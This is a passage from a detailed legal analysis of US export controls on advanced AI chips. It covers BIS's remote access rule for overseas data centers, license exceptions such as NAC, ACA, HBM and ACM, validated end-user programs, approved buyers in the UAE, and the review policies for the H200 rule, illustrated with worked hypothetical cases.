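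Chips in "linked data centers" are counted together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Nagoya, and its software moves jobs between the two, the total is 800 and the operator needs a license.

Almost every large cloud company balances work across its sites. If "balance workloads" is read broadly, all of a company's data centers in a region would be a single linked facility, and every Chinese customer in the region would count toward the same 12 million. A narrower reading would link sites only if they can work together on the Chinese customers' workloads. The narrower reading better fits BIS's concern about training, but the phrase describes routine cloud practice, which supports the broader one.

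"Indirect" access includes access through intermediaries. Suppose the Osaka operator leases 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Seoul, which rents half of them to a Hangzhou company. The operator has no contract with the Hangzhou company but still gives it access. If the reseller has described its business honestly, the operator knows enough to need a license. Whether the operator needs one if the reseller has lied depends on which warning signs the operator ignored.

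### Later changes of use and foreign-made servers

The 2009 opinion and the new control conflict most directly when the use of servers changes after export. When the Osaka operator takes on a Chinese tenant a year after buying its servers, it doesn't move, sell or lend them. But in the preamble, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer and requires a license from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export.

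Renting out computing power is therefore still generally not an export. In Wiley's view, BIS has considerably narrowed its old position but not abandoned it. That position still applies to rentals at or below the threshold, to chips outside the covered entries, and to customers that do not meet the headquarters test.

An operator also can't rely on the de minimis test. Under § 744.24, American chips remain controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server, however small their share of the server's value. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. A Taiwanese server maker that knows its machines are going to a data center with large Chinese customers can't avoid the requirement on the grounds that most of the machines' value is Taiwanese.

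### Commercial recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat as training an advanced model.

The exemption requires that the customer use the access exclusively for recommender systems and that reports be filed, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A shopping company that uses 3,000 rented H100s only to rank products meets the first condition, but it would not if its researchers also trained a chatbot on those chips.

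Recommender systems are becoming harder to define because some companies now build them with the same transformer designs as language models, and train them on text, images and video so that recommendations reflect the content of the items. The exemption clearly covers a model that only produces a ranking, but it may not cover one that can also answer questions or write product descriptions, even if the company uses that model mostly for ranking.

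Data center operators will also struggle to verify what a customer uses the chips for. They can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them, but training a large recommendation model looks much like training a language model on both measures. Unless operators negotiate a right to inspect the customer's software, they will depend mainly on what the customer tells them.

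### The 90 days for existing services

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to covered companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days to obtain a license. Counted from that date, the period ends on 17 February 2027, the same deadline that AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives. Operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions".

BIS requires operators to obtain the license within the period, not just apply for it. The normal procedure allows up to 90 days to resolve an application or send it to the President, so an operator that applied on the first day might still have no license when the period ends. It would then have to cut off its customer or risk the restrictions.

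The provision covers only services that had already reached the threshold when BIS published the rule. An operator that provided 700 H100s to a Chinese company in October and added 100 in December was below the threshold at publication, so it needed a license before adding them. The 90-day period also does not appear to cover new deliveries. A supplier that sends more H100s in January to a data center it knows serves a large Chinese tenant is making a new export.

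BIS threatened future restrictions and not simply a fine, which is unusual. If the operator received its chips lawfully and its tenant has not changed, it does not export or transfer anything by continuing to serve that tenant in March 2027. BIS might find it hard to prove a violation, and that may be why it chose this threat. It could refuse the operator later licenses or add it to the Entity List. For a company that needs new Nvidia chips every two or three years, either could be worse than a fine.

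BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Applications to sell the most capable chips directly to China still face that presumption, because BIS's H200 rule moved only chips below a TPP of 21,000, such as the H200 and the MI325X, to case-by-case review. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get licensed access to Nvidia's newest chips by renting them abroad than by buying them for a data center at home.

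### Were earlier deployments lawful?

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The assertions matter because General Prohibition Ten could apply to the chips in those deployments, and the May 2026 guidance tolerates the chips' continued use only until further notice.

BIS's best legal basis is the headquarters requirement, which covers chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. BIS can argue that this sometimes includes chips that someone else owns. For example, an operator might order 10,000 H100s to a Beijing company's specifications, finance them with that company's ten-year contract, and give nobody else access. The 2009 opinion concerned computing capacity as a service and probably does not protect a supplier who knew the hardware was for one Chinese company.

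The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud service, where a Chinese company was one of many customers using chips that the operator had bought for general use. Wiley states that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. In October 2023, BIS asked how it should address cloud access, which suggests that the rules it issued the same day did not already do so.

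The design of § 744.24 is also evidence against BIS's position. The headquarters requirement has no TPP threshold and no exemption for recommenders. If renting a chip to a Chinese company had always made that chip "for" the company, even a single H100 would have required a license, and BIS would have had little reason to add a control that starts at 758. BIS also called the new control an "extension", which suggests that the existing rules did not cover such rentals.

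BIS could reply that the two controls overlap, with the older one covering hardware that someone acquires for a particular Chinese company and the new one covering large amounts of computing power from any hardware. That reading gives both controls a purpose, but it supports a claim only about hardware dedicated to a particular company, not about everything that Chinese companies rented.

A statement in a preamble also cannot make past conduct illegal. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency can issue retroactive rules only if Congress has clearly authorized it. An operator would probably have to raise this as a defense, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the law companies use to challenge federal rules in court. Until BIS brings a case, its assertions will mostly affect banks, insurers and buyers of used servers,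 who may avoid the risk.

### Three hard cases

A Hangzhou AI company rents 600 H100s from an operator in Osaka and 600 from an unrelated operator in Seoul. Each set of chips has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 9.5 million, for a combined TPP of about 19 million. If the company runs separate projects at the two sites, the data centers aren't linked and neither operator needs a license.

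The answer could change if the customer uses its own software to connect the sites and train one model on both. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centers does not mention common ownership, so the customer's software might be enough to link them. Each operator would still need to know about the other's share. A provider has good reason to ask why a customer wants an unusually fast connection to a competitor's data center.

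Splitting work across data centers is easier for running models than for training them. Training requires chips to exchange data constantly, which is slower over long distances. Users' questions are independent, so a company can send them to ten small data centers almost as easily as to one large one. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their finished models abroad. BIS wrote that it wants to limit both uses, but a threshold for each data center limits running models much less than training them.

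A French developer runs its own language model on 5,000 H100s in a Marseille data center and sells access through an online interface. Chinese companies account for a fifth of the traffic, enough to occupy roughly 1,000 H100s with a combined TPP of 15.8 million. Has the data center given those companies indirect access to computing power?

The argument for requiring a license is that the chips run "for" those companies and that BIS included running models among the uses that concern it. But the customers cannot choose what the chips do. They buy answers from a French model, much as they might buy a translation. If this counted as computing power, the requirement would cover any online service that uses AI chips, and BIS would probably have said so if it had intended that. The developer's position is weaker if it lets customers train their own versions of the model, because they then use the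 chips to make something of their own.

The case of a Chinese developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Marseille to serve French users is much easier to decide. The customer is headquartered in China, so its users' nationality makes no difference. A French cloud company that runs a Chinese developer's published weights on its own account is in the opposite position, because it provides computing power to its own customers and not to the developer.

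Suppose a Chinese video company rents 2,500 H100s in Finland, using 2,000 to recommend videos and 500 to train a language model. If the 2,000 recommendation chips are exempt and do not count, the other 500 have a TPP of 7.9 million and the operator needs no license. If training the language model disqualifies the whole contract from the exemption, all 2,500 chips count and the total is 39.6 million.

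EconoTimes describes the exemption as applying to access "used exclusively" for recommenders, which suggests judging each block of chips by its use. The company would be wise to put the two projects in separate clusters under separate contracts, so that it can show which chips it used for each. If it uses 300 of the recommender chips, even for a week, to finish training the language model sooner, 800 chips are no longer exclusively for recommendations and the operator needs a license.

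### Arguments for and against the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency. The Shenzhen parent's Tokyo subsidiary would need a license to buy 1,000 H100s, but the parent could rent 10,000 in a nearby data center without one. In its press release, BIS said it wanted to align the protections for remote access with those for physical shipments. A company training a model needs computing power, and owning the chips adds little.

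Critics of restricting remote access can argue that renting chips to Chinese companies is safer for the United States than selling them. A data center operator can cut off a customer, and the chips remain where American and allied officials can inspect them. A Chinese company that can no longer rent may buy smuggled chips, or buy Huawei's and help Huawei improve them.

This objection has some force, but cutting off a tenant helps only if someone notices the problem before training finishes, because the tenant keeps the weights. Before November 2026, operators had no general duty to tell BIS who their tenants were. A license requirement preserves some of the advantages of renting, because BIS can approve a tenant with conditions.

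The risk of smuggling is harder to dismiss. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues conclude that many were AI servers because the average price per unit was high, about $350,000 to $450,000 for goods from Malaysia and Indonesia. This is reasonable evidence of a large trade through third countries, though it can't establish the total. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies have an alternative to renting chips that § 744.24 does little to prevent.

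The controls also have a gap for data centers in the United States. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in a data center in Osaka can try to rent chips in Ohio, and nobody needs a license under § 744.24. The government has more control over an American data center because it can search the facility and question its staff, but the company can still train its model there. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because it would let BIS control remote access.

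Operators object to the cost and uncertainty. They have to investigate the owners of every sizable customer, including those who buy through resellers, and as chips get faster each year, it will take fewer of them to reach a fixed threshold. In 2026 the threshold is 758 H100s or 201 GB300 processors, and in a few years it may be a few dozen chips. BIS could answer that the threshold should allow fewer of the faster chips because they train a model faster. It could also raise the threshold after reading the comments.

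The early commercial effects seem large. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis figure of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. It is uncertain how much of this is due to § 744.24, because BIS added the country requirements on the same day and the Megaspeed investigations had already made lenders nervous. The clearest sign that the remote access control itself had an effect is that operators were trying to sell chips because of their Chinese tenants.

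China's government opposes the rule. The foreign ministry said that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, and the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures without naming any. If China imposes them, a data center operator in a third country could face American penalties for serving a Chinese company and Chinese penalties for refusing to. Operators have until 19 January 2027 to ask BIS for clearer rules on linked data centers and mixed uses, but those that need a license for existing customers will have to apply well before BIS can revise the text.

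## License exceptions for advanced computing items

A dealer in Texas needs a license under part 742 to send either an H100 or an RTX 4090 gaming card to an animation studio in Hanoi, because both chips are in ECCN 3A090.a and Vietnam is in Country Group D:1. The dealer has to apply for a license to send the H100, but it can ship the gaming card under a license exception in part 740 as soon as it has a written purchase order.

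Each exception has its own section in part 740, with conditions on the item, the destination and the recipient. An exporter whose shipment meets those conditions must also check § 740.2, which lists circumstances in which no exception is available. For example, no exception is available if the transaction involves a company on the Unverified List, BIS's list of foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. If the Hanoi studio were on that list, the dealer would need a license for the gaming card too.

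### The short list in § 740.2(a)(9)

For advanced computing items, § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) rules out all but a few exceptions. In the December 2025 text of part 740, BIS applied this paragraph to shipments to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (apart from countries also in A:5 or A:6) and to buyers anywhere that meet the headquarters test. These exceptions remained available:

- TMP, for temporary exports, but only for inspection, testing, calibration or repair. The exporter normally has to bring the items back within a year.
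- RPL, for servicing and for one-for-one replacement of parts. If an H100 fails in a licensed data center in Riyadh, the supplier can send another, but it can't send ten to keep as spares.
- GOV, for the US government's own agencies and staff, such as an embassy.
- TSU, for the minimum technology and software that customers need to install, run and repair items they received lawfully, and for software updates that fix errors.
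- NAC and ACA, for gaming cards and less capable data center chips.
- HBM, for some older high-bandwidth memory.
- ACM, for manufacturing, and AIA, which in these places covered only model weights.

The list includes only parts of some exceptions. TMP normally lets a company show its products abroad for up to 120 days at one site, but the list omits that provision, so Nvidia would need a license to take an H100 server to a trade fair in Hanoi. For specified chipmaking equipment going to Macau or a D:5 country, the preceding paragraph allows only GOV.

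In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers, BIS (2026) referred exporters to the same list.

The list also affects people BIS probably didn't intend it to cover. Someone moving from Texas to Dubai with a desktop computer would normally rely on BAG, the exception for baggage and household goods. But BAG is not on the list, so it is unavailable if the computer contains an RTX 4090. ACA covers the card but requires a written purchase order, which a person moving their own computer doesn't have. Read literally, the rules require a license for the move.

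The December 2025 wording did not apply the list to the five countries that BIS added in November 2026. A seller to those countries should check whether BIS has since extended it to them. If not, the seller might argue that License Exception APP covers AI servers in 4A003.z, because APP covers computers in ECCN 4A003 going to many countries, including all five, with no upper limit on performance. But this reading would defeat much of the new country requirement, so shipping on that basis without BIS's written agreement would be unwise.

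### Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized

NAC and ACA are both in § 740.8 and cover the same items: everything in 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), everything in 4A090, and the matching ".z" items. But neither exception covers an item that meets the 3A090.a thresholds if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers.

The H100 and the L4 are therefore ineligible. The RTX 4090 qualifies because it is a gaming card. Nvidia's A30 is a data center chip, but it also qualifies because its TPP of 2,640 and performance density of about 3.2 put it in 3A090.b. For a ".z" item in one of the main encryption entries, such as 5A002.z, the exporter must also meet the conditions of ENC, the exception for encryption products.

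NAC was originally a single exception that required notice for some destinations but not others. BIS's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024) gave the two versions separate codes for customs filings. BIS amended the rules that April, and its *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* explains that the version without notice was renamed ACA. Which exception applies depends on both the destination and the buyer, as this table shows for RTX 4090 cards.

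| Shipment | Exception | Notice to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| From Texas to a Vietnamese studio in Hanoi | ACA | No |
| From Texas to a Chinese studio in Shanghai | NAC | Yes |
| From Texas to the Shanghai studio's Tokyo subsidiary | NAC | Yes |
| From the Shanghai studio to a buyer in Chengdu | ACA | No |
| From Texas to a Japanese studio in Tokyo | None needed | No |

The Chengdu sale needs no notice because ACA covers transfers within Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS can therefore examine the first buyer in China but may never learn about the next buyer. The Shanghai studio still needs a purchase order, and it can't use ACA if part 744 requires a license for the buyer or the buyer's intended use.

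ACA also limits the effect of the November 2026 country requirement. A supplier can still ship RTX 4090 cards to a computer shop in Kuala Lumpur without applying for a license, but would need one to ship H100s to a data center company there.

### How the 25-day notice works

Suppose the Shanghai studio wants 3,000 RTX 4090 cards. The dealer has to notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping, through the same online system that it would use for a license application. The notice has to include:

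- the card's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth;
- a datasheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed it;
- all licenses and NAC approvals for the same end user in the past 12 months;
- whether the cards are for a computing cluster and, if so, the cluster's total TPP when complete and who will use it.

For the last item, the dealer must state whether only a company headquartered in the United States or a trusted country (groups A:5 and A:6) will use the cluster, or others will too, for example through a cloud service. The studio's 3,000 cards have a combined TPP of about 15.9 million, roughly the same as 1,000 H100s. BIS therefore learns from the notice about a large cluster that it might miss if it looked only at the type of card.

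The 25 days start when the system registers the notice. During that time BIS may tell the dealer that it needs a license. If the dealer hears nothing, it can't assume it has permission and must check BIS's tracking system, which on the 25th day gives either a confirmation number for the customs filing or a refusal. After a refusal, the dealer can still apply for a license.

The clock stops during a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe or a system failure lasting several days. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 would have stopped it for about six weeks.

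One notice can cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user. The exporter can estimate future sales and ship in batches, with a purchase order for each batch, until it reaches the quantity or dollar value in the notice. To ship more after that, it has to notify BIS again.

This procedure suits a single large customer much better than retail sales, where the dealer doesn't know who the end users will be. That may be why Nvidia did not rely on NAC to keep the RTX 4090 in Chinese shops. In December 2023 it introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP just under 4,800, so sellers needed no exception.

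NAC usually gives exporters a quicker answer than a license application would. But § 740.8 contains no standard for refusing a notice, so they can't predict the result from the text.

### The exception for high-bandwidth memory

BIS created License Exception HBM together with the control on high-bandwidth memory. The exception is for chip designers in Macau or a D:5 country that use older high-bandwidth memory in products below the 3A090 thresholds, such as some networking chips.

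The memory must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical HBM2 stack qualifies because it moves 256 gigabytes per second from about 92 square millimeters, a density of 2.8. The next generation, HBM2E, is too dense, at roughly 3.7 or more. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a country in group A:5, with no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, meet this condition.

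BIS is mainly concerned that a buyer could order the memory for a harmless chip and put it in an AI processor instead. The designer therefore has to buy the memory directly from the exporter, which must ship it directly to the company that will package it with the designer's chip. Distributors can't take part. The packaging can't take place at a facility that makes advanced-node chips in Macau or a D:5 country.

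A packager that is headquartered in the United States or a country in group A:5 or A:6, and has no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other packager must send the finished chips back to the memory exporter, which counts the stacks inside them before forwarding the chips.

If the number of memory stacks in the finished chips differs from the number sent by more than 1 percent, the exporter has to treat the discrepancy as a red flag. Suppose it sent 10,000 stacks and the finished chips contain 9,850. It can't forward those chips, or send more memory to the same designer or packager, until it has explained the missing 150. If it can't explain them, it has to report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. An honest packager could lose that many stacks to ordinary manufacturing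 defects, so it would be wise for the packager to keep the defective stacks as evidence.

The finished chips normally have to be below the 3A090 thresholds, but a temporary general license can allow more capable chips for packagers from the United States and trusted countries. The license expires on 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Unless BIS extends it, a company that relies on it for a packaging plant in China has only a few weeks to get another authorization.

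### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule's exceptions

BIS also created three exceptions so it would not have to review every ordinary sale under the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list them as Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) for 18 allies and partners, Low Processing Performance (LPP) for limited amounts of computing power, and Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). The remote access rule removed AIA and LPP, according to Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that BIS kept ACM.

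**AIA** let buyers in the partner countries receive the most capable chips if their headquarters and ultimate parent were in those countries. The buyer had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the largest closed models. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate if the buyer's total TPP reached 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

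BIS removed the worldwide license requirement at the same time as License Exception AIA, so exports to allies are now easier. A German manufacturer that wants H100s no longer has to provide a certificate, and the seller needs neither a license nor an exception.

**LPP** provided the small-quantity allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year. All of a corporate group's subsidiaries shared one allowance, and exporters had to notify BIS before making shipments with a combined TPP of 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s.

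LPP's own terms allowed its use for all destinations except Macau and the D:5 countries, and excluded companies headquartered there. But BIS did not add LPP to the list in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii), so sellers could not use it for D:1 or D:4 countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The omission looks like an oversight, since Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also describes LPP as allowing chips to go anywhere except arms-embargoed countries.

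The end of LPP matters in the five countries with new license requirements. A Malaysian university that wants 64 H100s for medical research could have received them under LPP, but its supplier now needs a license. An exception for small orders would spare BIS many harmless applications. But a smuggler could divide a large order among shell companies. Ten such companies, each using its full LPP allowance, could have received almost 17,000 H100s in a year. BIS could address this with a much lower limit, such as 64 chips, and still help the university.

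**ACM** lets companies make, develop and store advanced computing items before they go to the final customer. A contract manufacturer in Penang can receive H100s under ACM, build them into servers and ship the servers to Japan. Without the exception, suppliers would have needed a license under the November 2026 requirement for each such factory in Malaysia or Thailand, even if no chip stayed there.

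In the December 2025 text, ACM had several limits:

- The recipient had to be a private company or individual. A company under the control of a foreign government did not qualify, so a factory under the control of a sovereign wealth fund would need another authorization.
- Neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent could have its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The items had to be going to customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries.
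- The exporter had to be able to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and update those records at least every six months.

BIS also narrowed AIA and ACM in its January 2025 foundry rule, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes. Since then, ACM has covered 3A090.a chips only if they come from an approved or authorized designer. Nvidia is such a designer, but the Penang start-up with the networking chip is not.

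ACM covers items only as far as the factory or warehouse, so the Penang manufacturer needs a license to deliver finished servers to a Malaysian data center company. It is less clear whether the manufacturer could keep 500 H100s to run simulations for designing its next server. That is "development" in the everyday sense, but the requirement that the items go to customers suggests that BIS meant ACM to cover chips passing through a factory, not chips installed there for years.

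| Exception | Items | Destinations | Main condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMP | Items for repair, inspection or testing | Most countries | Return, normally within a year | In force |
| RPL | Replacement parts and serviced items | Most countries | Lawful original export; one new part for each old one | In force |
| GOV | All advanced computing items | Most countries | Official use by the US government | In force |
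| TSU | Operating technology and software; error fixes | Most countries | Minimum needed for lawfully exported items | In force |
| NAC | Gaming cards; less capable data center chips | Macau, D:5, and companies headquartered there | Purchase order and 25-day notice | In force |
| ACA | Same as NAC | Other countries; resale within Macau and D:5 | Purchase order | In force |
| HBM | Memory with a density below 3.3 | Macau and D:5 | Direct sale to the chip designer and direct shipment to the packager | In force |
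| ACM | Advanced computing items for manufacturing | Outside Macau and D:5 | Private manufacturer, with records of chips in and out | Kept |
| AIA | Most capable chips; model weights | 18 partner countries; more for weights | Headquarters in a partner country | Removed |
| LPP | Most capable chips | Outside Macau and D:5 | Annual limit for each buyer | Removed |

The table omits the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients in the five new countries because it removes the license requirement itself and so is not a license exception. Gayed dates the exclusion's first monthly reporting cycle to 1 December 2026.

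### Validated data centers and approved buyers in the Emirates

BIS can also approve a recipient in advance under the validated end-user (VEU) program in § 748.15. According to Holland & Knight (2024), suppliers can then send specified items to the approved company without applying for individual licenses. One approval could replace many applications for a data center that buys chips, servers and network equipment from a dozen suppliers.

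BIS extended the Validated End-User (VEU) program to data centers, effective 2 October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, BIS aimed to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity and to reduce paperwork for suppliers. However, BIS can withdraw a company's approval. In August 2025, it announced that it would end the VEU status that Samsung and SK Hynix had relied on to obtain equipment for their chip plants in China.

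The AI Diffusion Rule divided the data center program in two. A *universal* VEU was a US or allied company that could build data centers in most of the world under one authorization. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner countries and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A *national* VEU needed a separate approval for each country and had a limit on its chips in each one.

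It is unclear whether the data center program still exists. Gayed writes that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from § 748.15 but elsewhere describes the change as removing the program's caps. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS described the rule as rescinding changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule. The data center program is three months older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so reversing only that rule's changes would restore the single authorization of 2024 without the caps. If BIS removed the whole framework, suppliers need individual licenses or another authorization. A company planning a data center should confirm with BIS that the program still exists before building its schedule around VEU status.

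The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement. Since July 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* has listed buyers there that can receive advanced computing items without a license under part 742. They include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, as well as the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42. Microsoft can therefore receive H100s in Abu Dhabi without a license, even though the exclusion for US companies in the five new countries doesn't apply there.

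Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, are also on the list, but their approval does not cover state-owned corporations. Other companies can ask to join by requesting an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.

The supplement relies on paragraphs of § 742.6 that BIS partly rewrote in November. BIS announced no change to the Emirati approvals in its summary of the remote access rule, so they presumably continue, but a supplier should check the current text. G42 and Core42 will lose their approvals on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. A supplier that takes an order from either company now, for delivery next spring, may need a license by the time the servers are ready.

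## How license applications are judged

In January 2026 BIS made it possible for Nvidia to sell H200s to companies in China by changing its license review policy, the standard it applies to license applications. Those sales still require a license. An exporter that needs a license and can't use an exception should look up the review policy before promising a delivery date.

### What the review policies mean

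BIS uses three main policies for advanced chips:

- Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant gives a strong reason for making an exception.
- Under a *presumption of approval*, BIS grants the license unless it finds a specific problem, such as a suspicious buyer.
- In *case-by-case review*, BIS starts from neither position and weighs the facts of the sale.

The regulations do not assign a probability of approval to any of these terms. A presumption of denial leaves more room for approval than a *policy of denial*, which BIS planned to apply to orders above the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps. Some applicants may have overcome the presumption of denial for China. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that BIS approved AI chips for Chinese buyers from December 2025. If the first of these licenses were for chips like the H200, BIS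 granted them while it still officially presumed denial.

### Who decides

BIS handles the application, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application they choose. BIS's *Part 750* also still gives this right to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the government abolished in 1999. An application that everyone argues over goes through these stages:

1. BIS has 9 days after registering the application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to the other departments.
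2. The departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. One that wants a denial must cite a legal basis, and one that doesn't answer counts as having no objection.
3. If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce official, decides within 14 days.
4. A dissenting department has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days.
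5. A department that loses there has 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. The Secretary of Commerce chairs the board, which also votes within 11 days.
6. The head of a department that still disagrees has 5 days to appeal to the President.

If every stage takes its full time, the total matches the 90-day limit in the regulations:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90 days

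Applications can take much longer because some delays don't count toward the processing deadline. One is the time needed for a pre-license check, in which US officials establish who the buyer is and whether it is reliable. If the buyer's government prevents the check, BIS can take that into account. The deadline can also exclude time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant or for another government's assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.

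A department that opposed H200 sales had little to gain by appealing to the President. President Trump had already announced on 8 December 2025 that approved customers in China could receive the chip, as BIS noted in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

If BIS intends to deny an application, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and what changes might allow approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS decides otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant has 45 days from then to appeal.

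A license covers only the items, parties and uses in the application. If the applicant obtained the license with a false or misleading statement, it is void from the day BIS issued it, so every shipment under it was unlicensed.

### Which policy applies to which buyer

| Items | Sale | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Processors below both H200 rule limits | From the United States to an end user in China or Macau, with the required certifications | Case by case |
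| The same processors | From a third country to China, or from one buyer to another within China | Presumption of denial |
| The same processors | To any other D:5 country | Presumption of denial |
| Processors above either limit | To China, Macau or another D:5 country | Presumption of denial |
| Any 3A090 processor or 4A090 computer | To a Chinese-headquartered company in another country | Presumption of denial |
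| High-bandwidth memory | To a company in Macau or a D:5 country with its headquarters and ultimate parent elsewhere | Presumption of approval |
| High-bandwidth memory | Any other sale that needs a license under § 742.6 | Presumption of denial |

These policies come from § 742.6(b)(10), as it appeared in the eCFR in June 2026. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to them.

The buyer's ownership matters for the two memory policies but mostly doesn't for the policy on processors in China. A South Korean company's factory in Wuxi can expect approval for high-bandwidth memory. But BIS presumes denial if an American bank applies for a B200 server for its Shanghai office, because the presumption of denial covers every application for a D:5 country that doesn't qualify for case-by-case review. It also applies whenever an application meets the criteria of more than one policy,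 so the bank can't choose a more favorable one.

For chipmaking equipment, § 742.6 refers to the review policy in § 744.23(d). BIS presumes approval for buyers headquartered in the United States or a trusted country (groups A:5 and A:6), unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns most of the buyer. It generally presumes denial for Chinese-owned buyers. BIS reviews the remaining applications case by case, including those where the buyer could get an equivalent foreign product that isn't subject to the license requirement, since denial would then achieve little.

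The review policy for buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, is less certain. The AI Diffusion Rule's policy, which presumed approval up to each country's cap, stayed in the code until the November 2026 rule removed it. The October 2023 rule generally favored buyers in these countries if they had no Chinese parent, but BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule doesn't give a review policy for them or for buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS reviews applications under § 744.24, the remote access control, case by case.

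### The H200 rule's two limits

BIS reviews an application for China or Macau case by case only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This bandwidth, which is not part of the 3A090 thresholds, is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with its working memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
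| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Below both limits |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Below both limits |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Below both limits |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both limits |

The MI325X is 80 points, or 0.4 percent, below the TPP limit. BIS names it as an eligible chip and seems to have set the limit so that it would qualify.

Nvidia's B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips, was still under government review in July 2026, according to the news site Forkast. Press reports have described it as about half of Nvidia's largest Blackwell processor, which has a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits. That would give the B30A a TPP of about 30,000 at 4 bits, well above the limit of 21,000. Its TPP at 8 bits would probably be below the limit, but the highest value counts, so BIS would presume denial unless it changed the rule.

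A designer might try to get around the memory bandwidth limit by connecting memory through the links that join processors. BIS counts memory traffic over those links as "interconnect bandwidth", which the rule does not limit. But the applicant has to report interconnect bandwidth too, so BIS can see the workaround and refuse the license.

According to BIS's summary of the rule, an eligible chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026, but the text BIS added to the code doesn't include that condition. A chip that Nvidia launched in June 2026 with a TPP of 20,000 would therefore face a presumption of denial under the summary but case-by-case review under the code. An applicant could rely on the code, but BIS could still refuse the license on the merits.

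### What the applicant has to certify

An applicant must also make a series of certifications. BIS presumes denial if any are missing, though the applicant can submit some later, as long as BIS receives them before the goods ship. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns that a mistaken certification could turn a licensed sale into a violation, because a false statement voids the license.

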